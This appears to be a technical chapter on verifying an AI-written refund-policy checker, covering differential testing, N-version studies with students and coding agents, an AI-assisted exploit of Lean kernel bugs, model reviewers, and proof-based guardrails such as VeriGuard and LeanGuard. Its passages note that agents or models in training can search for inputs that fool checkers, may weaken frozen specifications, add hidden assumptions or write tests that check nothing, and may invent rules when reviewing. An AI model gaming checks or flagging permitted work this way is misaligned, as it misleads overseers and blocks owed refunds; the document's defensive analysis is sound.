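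The shop can also make mutants from the gate's past errors. Two of the seven mutants, the `>= 30` boundary and the comparison with a single refund, are errors the generator made in the first version of the gate. When the weekly audit confirms another error in the gate, the programmer can fix it and keep the faulty version as a mutant, along with a test that kills it.

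## Second checkers and AI reviewers

Test sets and planted faults both require someone to work out the right verdict for every case. Differential testing avoids most of that work. The reviewer gets a second checker for the same rules, runs both on many inputs and examines only those on which they disagree. When they disagree, either at least one checker is wrong or the rule can be read in two ways.

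Suppose the shop compares the first version of `allow_refund` with a checker that another programmer wrote from rules R1 to R4. If that programmer read the rules correctly, the two checkers will give different results for a request on day 30 and for a second $50 refund on an $80 order. Nobody has to know in advance that those cases matter, as long as the inputs include some like them.

Purely random inputs often fail to reveal disagreements between two checkers. If a program picks every field at random, many requests will break several rules at once, and both checkers will refuse them. For example, any working checker refuses a refund on an order that is still in transit, so such an order can't reveal a disagreement about day 30. It works better to start from compliant requests and change one or two fields, using values near the limits and adding earlier refunds to some orders.

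One fault can cause thousands of disagreements. The reviewer can take one case and reset its fields to ordinary values, one at a time, keeping each change only if the verdicts still differ. The fields she can't reset without ending the disagreement usually point to the cause. A programmer then repairs the faulty checker, or the policy's owner clarifies the wording. The programmer should work from the policy, because copying a line from the other checker makes the two more alike, and their later agreement is then weaker evidence that they are correct.

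Agreement between two checkers is weak evidence that they are correct if they share a source of error. The first version of the gate and the repaired one both accept a refund of −$50, so comparing them would not expose this error. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, criticise two earlier experiments for treating an output as correct whenever both programs agreed, because this could have missed any error the programs had in common.

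### Accepting only when both accept

The shop can also run both checkers in production and pay only when both accept. Engineers have used pairs of programs this way for decades. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs control the slats and flaps and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red if two programs disagree. Both systems have a safe state to fall back on when this happens, and the refund gate can fall back on passing the request to an employee.

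Let p be the false accept rate of each checker. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept a violating request is p², so two checkers with a rate of 1% have a joint rate of 0.01%. In general, the joint rate is

p² + φp(1 − p)

where φ is the correlation between the two checkers' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both checkers accept exactly the same violations.

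| Correlation (φ) | Violations that both accept | Improvement on one checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 3 times |
| 1 | 1% | None |

A correlation of 0.3 sounds modest, but it makes the joint rate about 31 times as high as independence would.

The second checker also refuses more entitled customers, since either checker can block a refund. If each has a false reject rate of 3% and their errors are independent, the pair wrongly refuses 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%, of entitled customers. Correlation lowers this rate a little, because some of the wrong refusals coincide. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 proposed refunds, of which 2% break the policy, and applies the same correlation to both kinds of error.

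| | One checker | Two, independent | Two, φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper refunds paid | 2 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Entitled customers refused | 294 | 579 | 494 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the second checker stops between one and two improper refunds and blocks refunds to 200 more customers who were owed them. That isn't worthwhile for $50 refunds but may be for refunds above $500, so the shop could use the second checker only for those.

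The shop could also refuse a request only when both checkers refuse it, and send it to an employee when they disagree. In the same example, employees would receive about 402 requests, and the shop would wrongly refuse only 94 customers outright. The number of improper refunds that both checkers accept stays at 0.6, although employees could let a few more through.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

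The main question is therefore how large the correlation is. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested in 1986.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on one million more inputs and compared its results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

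The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed. According to a recount in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), 127 inputs with joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently.

About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can change the result in borderline cases. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees.

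Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had tested and improved. Neither separation nor experience prevented shared faults. All the common faults in their preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming replied that a better development process would make the failures independent. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not reject the method.

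### Forty-eight programs by AI agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They requested 69 programs from the original specification, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed 200 random tests and went on to the million inputs.

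Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the failures came from two conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This mistake appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust programs, and the number of shared failures among the programs in each language was the same, 419.

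Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority vote in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 11,844 groups (68%) never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful.

The averages overstate how much voting helps. One program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program mean, and almost any two other programs would outvote it. Voting also did little against the common mistake. The worst groups failed 419 times, and the 5,452 groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures each, as one would expect if a single shared fault caused nearly all the failures. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and 5,406 groups contain at least two of them, which is almost exactly the number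 of groups that failed.

Choosing better programs might have worked as well as combining them, since 27 of the 48 programs (56%) never failed, including all 11 from OpenAI's Codex. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which programs won't fail, and voting protects against an unlucky choice.

### What reduces shared failures

The circle mistake dominates the results of Ron and colleagues because they used only one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs.

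If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, they would share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average by chance alone. For example, programs that fail six and five of 30 tests would share one. Nogueira and colleagues measured how many standard deviations the actual number of shared failures lay above this expectation. The average was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Some of this excess arises because certain tests are harder for every program, but a violation that both checkers miss still gets through, whatever the reason they miss it.

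| What differed | Ron and colleagues | Nogueira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programming language | 81 of 146 pairs failed on identical inputs | Slightly fewer shared failures |
| Agent or model | 87 of 158 pairs from different agents failed on identical inputs | Fewer shared failures, especially on edge cases |
| Style of prompt | Not compared | Almost no effect |

(The pairs in the second column are those in which both programs failed at least once.)

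Changing the model therefore helped most, but how much it helped depended on which models were paired. GPT-OSS paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 0.80, while two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40 as a pair. Asking for an unconventional solution made hardly any difference. Even programs with different structures often failed on the same inputs.

Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. The absolute gains were small, with the share of problems solved without any error rising from 88% for one program to 91% for five. Groups from a single model reached 94%, perhaps because the strongest models had the most surviving programs and so supplied most of those groups. Variety alone is not a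 good reason to replace a very good generator with a mediocre one. The models in this study were well behind the best available in 2026.

None of these experiments supports multiplying two checkers' error rates to get a joint rate. Direct testing can't justify the calculation either, because supporting a joint rate of 0.01% at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 violating requests with no false accept by the pair. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli make the same point about software on which lives depend, where failure rates are so low that no experiment could justify assuming independence. The shop should test the two checkers as a pair and report the upper bound that the test supports, even if it is no lower than the bound for one checker.

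It can also make the second checker different on purpose. The gate decides each request as it arrives, using the shop's order database. A second checker could instead add up each order's payments and refunds in the payment provider's records and refuse any refund that would push the balance below zero. It would enforce only R3, but a fault in the order database would not affect it, and it would need no separate step to count earlier refunds because the balance already includes them. For R2, a second programmer could ask the owner what "within 30 days" means and write a separate specification, since two checkers built from the same mistaken specification will agree. Organisational independence, such as a separate manager, does not create these differences by itself.

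### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, someone put proof checkers to a harder test by building an input to get past two of them. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof in that language, has several independent counterparts, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. According to slides from Lean (2026), disagreement between such kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

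On July 25, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that Lean's command for listing unproved assumptions found none. He used the bug behind the disproof to prove that 0 = 1.

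Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the cause in a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When a Lean program defines certain complex data types, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type and checks that. The auxiliary type left out parameters that none of the original type's fields used, so the kernel never checked them. Kumar's proof put an invalid expression in such a parameter and used it to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

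Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the software that reads source code checks those parameters first. The proof instead used a metaprogram, a program that generates Lean definitions, to send the definition straight to the kernel.

The bug in nanoda was unrelated. Nanoda did check the parameter, but it didn't verify the type name in a projection, an expression that takes one field out of a structure. The invalid expression in the proof was a projection that applied one structure's field to a value of a different structure. The official kernel never checked this expression, and the old version of nanoda checked it but accepted it. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

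On July 28, 2026, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The Lean team submitted a fix within an hour and, after review, changed the kernel to check the missing parameters. In a release note that day, the team warned that the bug also worked against comparator, its recommended tool for checking proofs that may be dishonest, and advised users to update nanoda as well. The team also promised more testing and more independent kernels.

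The developers also kept the bug as a test for other kernels. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* lists 19 programs, 15 of which reject the false proof. An old official version still accepts it, so anyone still using that version remains exposed.

Brossard and de Moura draw different lessons from the incident. Brossard stresses that a second kernel was not enough to stop this proof. In the postmortem, de Moura argues that independent checking still works, because the proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. The lean4lean kernel, though a separate project, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had carried over that part of the official code.

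The arithmetic with p and φ describes violations that are not aimed at the checkers' weaknesses, so it does not apply to an input like Kumar's, a proof designed to exploit a weakness in each checker. Two checkers could have a joint false accept rate of one in a billion on ordinary inputs and still both accept an input built to fool them. A model in training, or an agent that retries after each rejection, can also search for such inputs. The second checker makes the search harder, but its verdicts should stay hidden from the agent because each one would help the search.

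De Moura expected more such bugs because AI models are good at exploiting them. Lean's release notes of September 14, 2026 describe three more, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with help from the company's internal models. The current version of nanoda caught both exploits of the first bug but accepted the false proof based on the second. The third bug corrupted the memory of Lean's runtime software, so it didn't affect kernels that don't use that software. A second kernel written in another language would have stopped two of the three bugs.

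### A language model as reviewer

These discoveries also show that models can be useful reviewers. A week before the Collatz bug became known, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault outside the kernel that GPT-5.6 found in a code review. The resulting false proof relied on an extra assumption about Lean's compiler, which users could see by listing the proof's assumptions, as Lean's guidance recommends.

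A shop that asks a model to review its refund gate will probably not get such a thorough search by default. The least useful approach is to ask the model that wrote the code, in the same conversation, whether the code is correct. That conversation already contains the model's reading of "within 30 days", its explanation of the code and its tests, all of which support the conclusion that the code is correct.

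Starting a fresh conversation removes that material, as long as the shop doesn't put it back. The reviewing model should get the policy, the owner's answers, the code and a description of the data, but not the generator's explanation or test cases. Comments in the code can also mislead the reviewer. In the first version of `allow_refund`, the comment "R3" is beside a line that compares only a single refund with the sum paid, so a reviewer could wrongly assume that the line enforces R3. A program can strip the comments before the review.

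A fresh conversation still uses the same model, so a model reviewing its own checker may miss the mistakes it made when writing it. In a study by Nogueira and colleagues, programs written by the same model in separate attempts at a problem shared more failures than programs written by different models. The difference more than doubled on edge cases, where checkers often have faults. This evidence is indirect because a model may be better or worse at finding a mistake in existing code than at avoiding it while writing.

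A reviewer from another model family should therefore help, but only partly. The repair loop of Amrollahi and colleagues fixed more of GPT's translations when Claude diagnosed the errors than when GPT did. But Claude also did well on its own translations, so the gain may come as much from its skill at diagnosis as from its being a different model. The shop should choose a reviewer that has performed well on faulty checkers and, if two candidates perform about equally, prefer the one from a different family.

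#### Requiring a counterexample

The form of the answer matters as well. A reviewing model that writes "R3 may not handle partial refunds correctly" leaves a person to find out whether this is true. The shop can instead require a counterexample, with four parts:

- the full request and order record
- the clause that decides the case
- the verdict that the clause requires
- the verdict that the gate will give

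For R3, the counterexample could be the second $50 refund on an $80 order, which the clause forbids and the first version of the gate accepts. A program can run the request through the gate and discard the report if the gate gives the required verdict. A person reads only the remaining reports and compares each with the clause.

That last step is still necessary because a model asked to find faults may invent a rule. For example, it might correctly report that the gate pays a refund to a customer with five earlier returns, but call this a fault even though R1 to R4 allow it. The instructions should also permit the answer "none found", so that the model doesn't have to report a fault when the gate is correct.

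The proofs of a contradiction in Lean were counterexamples of this kind. Anyone with the affected version could run them and see the kernel accept a falsehood, so nobody had to trust the model that helped find them. Gopinathan's short version also led the developers to the faulty code more directly than the original Collatz repository did.

An answer of "none found" is much weaker evidence, and how weak depends on how often the reviewer misses real faults. The shop can measure this by giving the model each mutant of its gate in a separate conversation, mixing in a few copies of the correct gate, and counting how many mutants the model refutes with a valid counterexample. Faults the generator actually made are a better test, because the models in Mahmud's experiment missed real bugs about three times as often as planted ones.

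Repeating the review is worthwhile even if the model's answers vary. Inconsistent verdicts are a problem when they decide whether a customer gets paid, but a reviewer is useful even if it finds a fault in only one run out of five. Once a person confirms the counterexample, it goes into the gate's test set with its required verdict, and an ordinary program can then check it every time.

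## Proving parts of the checking chain

A proof covers every request a gate might receive, while reviewers can try only some of them. Few shops could afford to prove everything the refund gate depends on, because the proof would have to include the order database, the clock and the payment software. Smaller proofs cost less and can cover one answer from a solver, one run of a compiler or one rule in the gate.

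### Certificates for single answers

A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a certificate, which is evidence that lets a much simpler program confirm the answer. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60 is 12, and adds the equation 12 = 3 × 84 − 4 × 60. The simpler program checks that 12 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 12 and can't be larger than 12. These checks confirm the answer even if the program that found it has bugs.

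Certificates are especially useful for solvers. When a solver reports that a set of constraints can all be true, it can supply values that make them true, and anyone can check the answer by substituting those values. An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that no such values exist, so it can't be checked this way. A solver's finding that two translations of R3 are equivalent is an "unsatisfiable" answer. Philipp found four solvers, including the widely used z3, that sometimes answered "unsatisfiable" for constraints that could be satisfied.

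His smallest example has two variables, x and y, each true or false, and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate adds two more clauses, each with a hint that lists the earlier clauses needed to confirm it:

5. x (hint: 1, 2)
6. the empty clause (hint: 5, 3, 4)

To confirm clause 5, the checker assumes the opposite, that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. To confirm clause 6, the empty clause, the checker starts from clause 5, which makes x true. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, which violates clause 4, since that clause requires x or y to be false. The empty clause contains nothing that could make it true, so confirming it shows that the four original clauses contradict one another.

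A program could try all four combinations of two variables, but it could not try every combination of 300. A checker with hints only follows the listed steps in either case. Because the solver does the searching, the checker can be small enough to prove correct. Philipp's checkers accepted certificates of up to 4.6 gigabytes.

An unproved certificate checker can undo this benefit. Philipp found three that accepted "proofs" of contradiction for clauses that could all be true at once. One treated a number with a leading zero as octal, so it read −010 as −8. A certificate can also be valid for the wrong problem. The solver Sundance ignored a command that withdrew a constraint, and then correctly proved that x cannot equal both 1 and 2. The actual problem only required x to equal 2. A checker therefore has to read the original problem instead of relying on the solver's version.

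The refund gate could issue certificates too. When it accepts a $600 refund, it could return the approval number, and a short program could look up that record. R3 is harder to certify because it depends on there being no other refunds on the order, and a list with one refund missing looks like a complete list. The gate would need evidence of the total, such as the order's balance in the payment provider's records.

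### Checking each run of a compiler

Translation validation applies the same idea to compilers. Engineers run an unproved compiler and then prove that the particular output matches its source. They could instead prove once that the compiler always translates correctly, but such projects have often taken several people several years.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that does this for Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles such as drones. Copilot's compiler turns each monitor into a C program, and CopilotVerifier tries to prove that the two behave identically. Building the tool took just under a year.

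In one example, the specification for a thermostat averages the last five temperatures, turning the heat on when the average is below 18°C and off when it is above 21°C. The specification describes an endless stream of temperatures, but the C program stores only five in an array, overwriting the oldest with each new one. CopilotVerifier has to prove that the array always holds the five most recent values in the stream.

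The verification begins with the starting values, which are all 19.5 in both versions. This takes five small proofs. It then assumes that the two versions agree at an arbitrary moment and proves that they still agree after both receive the same arbitrary temperature. It also proves that they turn the heat on or off at the same times and that the program never reads outside the array. These steps take 44 more proofs, all done by a solver. Because the versions agree at the start and every step preserves the agreement, they agree for every possible series of temperatures.

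Running CopilotVerifier on Copilot's own test examples exposed bugs in the compiler. Scott and colleagues cite eight bug reports: two about unsafe use of memory, four about faulty C code and two about differences in meaning between the specification and the C program. In one of the last two, a function that returns the sign of a number gave 0 for zero in the specification but 1 in the C program. Copilot's developers have fixed all eight bugs. They also test Copilot with random inputs, but Scott and colleagues think such tests would probably have missed some of the memory faults.

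#### Evidence for auditors

Aviation auditors have to understand and accept the evidence for a monitor, but thousands of lines of solver input are hard to read. For each small proof, CopilotVerifier can therefore print a description of what the proof shows, the formula, and the exact question it sent to the solver. Engineers can arrange these in a diagram that leads from the main claim, through smaller claims, to the solver's answers. Scott and colleagues describe the work of making this evidence acceptable to auditors as ongoing, so they have not yet shown that an auditor will accept it.

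NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors verified this way. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The engineers justified the flights by combining the proof with random tests and measurements of time and memory use, which the proof doesn't cover.

#### What the engineers still trust

CopilotVerifier uses Clang, a C compiler, to turn the C program into a lower-level form, which it then analyses using mathematical models of that form and of the Copilot language. Clang and both models must be correct. The solver must also be correct, since Scott and colleagues describe no certificates for its answers. The engineers also write the functions that respond to an alarm, and one of these functions could overwrite the monitor's memory.

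CopilotVerifier always examines a version compiled with optimisation turned off. If the drone runs an optimised version, Clang must also have optimised it correctly.

The tool sometimes fails to prove that a correct program is correct. By default, it treats calculations with decimal fractions as black boxes and checks only that both versions apply the same operations in the same order. If the C compiler replaces 150/255 with 0.588 in advance, the operations no longer match and the proof can fail. An engineer can usually fix this by rewriting the specification. In other cases, she has to state a fact the tool can't derive, such as a limit on a sensor's values, which the tool then assumes without proof.

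A successful proof also doesn't show whether 18°C is the right temperature for turning on the heat. If someone writes 81 in the specification by mistake, the C program will use 81.

### Proofs about an agent's policy code

Copilot monitors start from a precise language, but most policies for AI agents start from English. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write both a Python policy function and a formal contract for it. The contract has preconditions, which the function may assume about its inputs, and postconditions, which must be true when it finishes.

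For R3, the precondition could be that no amount is negative. The postcondition could be:

if the function accepts, then earlier refunds + current refund ≤ sum paid

VeriGuard first lists ambiguities in the request and asks the user to resolve them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading. A model then writes tests and revises the function until it passes them. Next, the program verifier Nagini tries to prove that every input meeting the preconditions leads to a result meeting the postconditions. If the proof fails, the model uses the verifier's error report to revise the code. The first version of `allow_refund` would fail at this step because it never reads the earlier refunds. The loop also stops after a set number of attempts, even without a proof, so a shop should confirm that its function was proved.

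In tests with four kinds of attack on AI agents, VeriGuard and a simpler guardrail both reduced the share of successful attacks to zero. The simpler guardrail asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy. Agents completed more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard than with the simpler guardrail.

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | Tasks completed, simpler guardrail | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
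|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

The proof may have contributed little to these results. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, successful attacks fell to zero before the proof step. But a fixed set of attacks is a poor test of a proof, which is meant to cover inputs that nobody has tried. The share of tasks completed depended heavily on how the system responded to a violation. It was 0% if the system ended the whole task, 44.6% if it stopped only the offending tool call, and 63.3% if it also told the agent which policy it had broken and asked for a new plan.

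On a benchmark that bars certain users from certain web activities, 5–9% of the actions that VeriGuard blocked should have been allowed. Code that meets its contract can still make such mistakes if the contract or the inputs are wrong. VeriGuard uses language models both to write the contract and to extract the function's inputs from the agent's records each time the function runs. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user confirming that the contract expresses what they want.

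#### One proof for every policy

LeanGuard, the monitor by Sankar and colleagues, divides the work differently. VeriGuard needs a new proof for each policy function. In LeanGuard, people write the rules in a restricted form, and a single theorem covers the program that applies them. The program allows a tool call only if:

- at least one rule permits it
- every requirement that applies is met
- no prohibition applies
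- no rule produced an error, for example because data was missing

A rule can also depend on earlier events, such as whether the agent has already looked up the order. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so customers don't wait for this check.

Because the theorem holds for every policy, it can't show that a particular policy is right. If someone leaves the word "total" out of R3, LeanGuard will correctly enforce the weaker rule. LeanGuard's three policies for τ²-bench contain 45 rules in 583 lines. A model drafted the policies, and people corrected them by hand.

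Agents in the benchmark made at least 33 calls that the policies forbid without LeanGuard, and none with it. The zero is guaranteed by design, because the same policies are used to block calls and to count violations. For a more independent, though less reliable, measure, a language model judged the conversations against the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% when LeanGuard blocked calls and told the agent why. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They completed 68.9% when LeanGuard blocked calls without giving a reason.

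LeanGuard interfered with ordinary tasks much more on a second benchmark, which included deliberate attacks. Direct attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Sankar and colleagues had given the agents permission only to read data, so tasks that required a change failed. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely need changes, success stayed at about 75% while successful attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The loss of success on ordinary tasks therefore depends largely on which permissions people grant, and the theorem doesn't determine what those should be.

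Lean can also search for a small change that would make a blocked call acceptable, and prove that the policy allows the new call. Sankar and colleagues tested this on 252 recorded calls that had been blocked because of a wrong value. The search found a proved repair for 88 of them, in a median of two milliseconds. In 64 of these, the repair was to send the refund to the original payment method. If a second $50 refund on an $80 order were blocked, such a search could propose $30 instead. The proof would show only that the policy allows $30, and the shop would still have to decide whether to offer it.

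### Proofs that demand too little

A proof can succeed because the specification requires almost nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this might happen with programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they reproduced another group's method for generating verified code and ran it ten times on each of 164 short programming problems.

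Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had proved basic properties, such as that the program would finish, but nothing general about whether its answers were right. The files contained examples with expected answers, but Dafny assumed that those examples were correct instead of proving it. The prompt for this method includes a sample program with no postcondition, which the model probably copied.

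Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a property defined in a separate specification file. Some of the other 98.1% may still have had meaningful postconditions written directly into the program, such as "the result is twice the input". The 1.9% also includes any program whose postcondition refers to a named property, even if that property is always true.

Even a postcondition that looks relevant can be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition refers to a property called `MaxCorrect`, which requires only that the result is zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore gets a valid proof.

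Their own system rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to a property in the specification. On one benchmark, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5%) still failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. These failures could come from weak specifications, mistakes in the tests, or mistakes in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

A reviewer can test a specification without running the program. She checks that the postcondition accepts outputs she knows are right and rejects outputs she knows are wrong. Vempaty and colleagues applied four checks, including this one, to 1,316 programs that had been proved and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed all four.

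For R3, suppose the postcondition is that the gate accepts a refund only if the refund does not exceed the sum paid. The first version of the gate meets this condition, so its proof would succeed. But the postcondition is too weak, because it allows the case from the clause review of a $30.01 refund after an earlier $50.

Another common weakness is a specification that covers only acceptances. "If the gate accepts, all four rules hold" is true of a gate that refuses everyone. The specification should also require the gate to accept whenever all four rules hold.

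### The zero-trust farm

Philipp's preprint of November 2026 combines certificates, translation validation and proofs about code. In what he calls a verification farm, AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for a set of certificate checkers. The agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, produced 44,653 lines of definitions and proofs for Isabelle, a proof assistant, and 87,245 lines of Rust. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, about 5,100 lines, but nobody reviewed the generated code or proofs. The farm freezes each specification once it passes review so that the agents working from it can't weaken it to make their task easier.

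Most certificate formats have two verified checkers. Agents first wrote a specification in Isabelle, a proof and a slow reference checker. Other agents then wrote a faster checker in Rust and proved it correct with the program verifier Verus. When both checkers run, a false certificate passes only if both accept it. The format for bit-level and decimal-fraction arithmetic has only one checker.

The two checkers are not fully independent. The agents that wrote the Rust version read the Isabelle definitions, and almost all the agents used the same model. Philipp expects shared errors to matter less for proofs, which different tools check, than for specifications and reviews.

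Using Verus is also circular, because Verus relies on z3, one of the solvers the farm is supposed to check. The farm therefore requires a certificate for every answer z3 gives when Verus verifies the checkers. It also uses translation validation to confirm that the last step of Verus's translation produced the right query for z3.

All 3,726 questions passed both tests. The pairs of checkers certified 3,710 of them, and the single checker certified the other 16. This took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus took. The questions came from the three Rust checkers and 17 small example programs, which Philipp or an agent had written. The result therefore shows that the farm can handle the code it was designed for, but not how much of other people's code it could handle.

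#### The trust manifest

Philipp calls his list of what must still be trusted a trust manifest. Besides the input and output routines, it includes the core of Isabelle, the compilers and the part of Verus that interprets Rust code. It also lists every place where a proof assumes something instead of proving it. A tool compares this list with the code and raises an error if they differ, so an agent can't add an assumption unnoticed.

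A listed component can still be unsafe. Philipp knows of three bugs in the part of Verus that interprets Rust, and each lets someone prove a false statement. The certificates for those proofs would be valid, because the mistake happens before Verus sends z3 a query. He argues that the farm's results still hold, because a checker that doesn't run Verus has also accepted every certificate the farm relies on.

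#### How well the farm's evidence held up

Philipp planted faults in the verified code and checked whether the proofs still succeeded. Verification caught 396 (80.5%) of the 492 mutants that compiled. The 96 that still verified show what the specifications leave out. In 32 of them, the checker rejected more valid certificates than before, which the specification allows because it only requires accepted certificates to be right. Another 19 were in example functions whose postconditions were missing or too weak to detect the change. Planting faults in proved code is therefore a practical way to find weak specifications.

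The unproved code did worse. One program that reads solver questions had neither a proof nor a second version to compare it with, and the agents' original tests missed 15 of the 18 faults planted in it. Three of the missed faults could have led the farm to certify a false claim, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", the same mistake as in R2. The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18 faults.

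Separate agents reviewed the specification for the translation step six times before Philipp froze it, and it failed four of those reviews. The agents' own validation program reported full success every time. In the fourth review, an agent produced a complete example in which the farm certified and validated a false claim. Two of the farm's programs had interpreted the same symbol differently. Philipp kept the example as a permanent test.

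He also planted faults to find out whether the farm's safeguards would stop them. The table gives the number of faults in each class.

| Class of fault | Planted | Accepted at first | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 | Not retested |
| Edit to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden assumption in a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
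| Altered verdict message | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Faulty translation | 39 | 0 | Not retested |

The verified checkers stopped every false certificate. All 14 faults that got through did so because of gaps in the ordinary code and procedures around the checkers. The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because Philipp repaired the farm with these faults in mind and then tested it on the same ones.

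Philipp, the preprint's only author, built and tested the system himself. Anyone can recheck the certificates and proofs, but the account of how often reviews failed comes from one project. Philipp says it describes what happened there and does not estimate how often reviews would fail in general.

### What to prove in the refund gate

A proof for a rule is worth the effort if the rule's owner has settled its exact meaning, tests can't cover the situations that matter, and a fault would cost more than the proof. The refund gate's rules differ most in whether tests can cover those situations.

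R1, R2 and R4 each depend on one or two values in a single request. For R2, a script can hold everything else constant and try every whole number of days from 0 to 1,000. Within that range, this is as conclusive as a proof, and much easier.

R3 is different because it concerns a whole series of refunds, and no set of tests can include every series. To prove R3, let P be the sum paid and T the recorded total of refunds so far, both in whole cents. T starts at 0, which does not exceed P. The gate accepts a new refund of amount a only if T + a ≤ P, and the new total is T + a. The total therefore never exceeds P, however many refunds the customer requests.

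This proof is correct, but a customer can still get too much money. The repaired gate accepts a refund request for −$50. On an $80 order, this request pays nothing but lowers the recorded total to −$50. The customer can then get a refund of $80, which brings the total to $30, and another of $50, which brings it to $80. The recorded total never exceeds the $80 the customer paid, but the customer has received $130.

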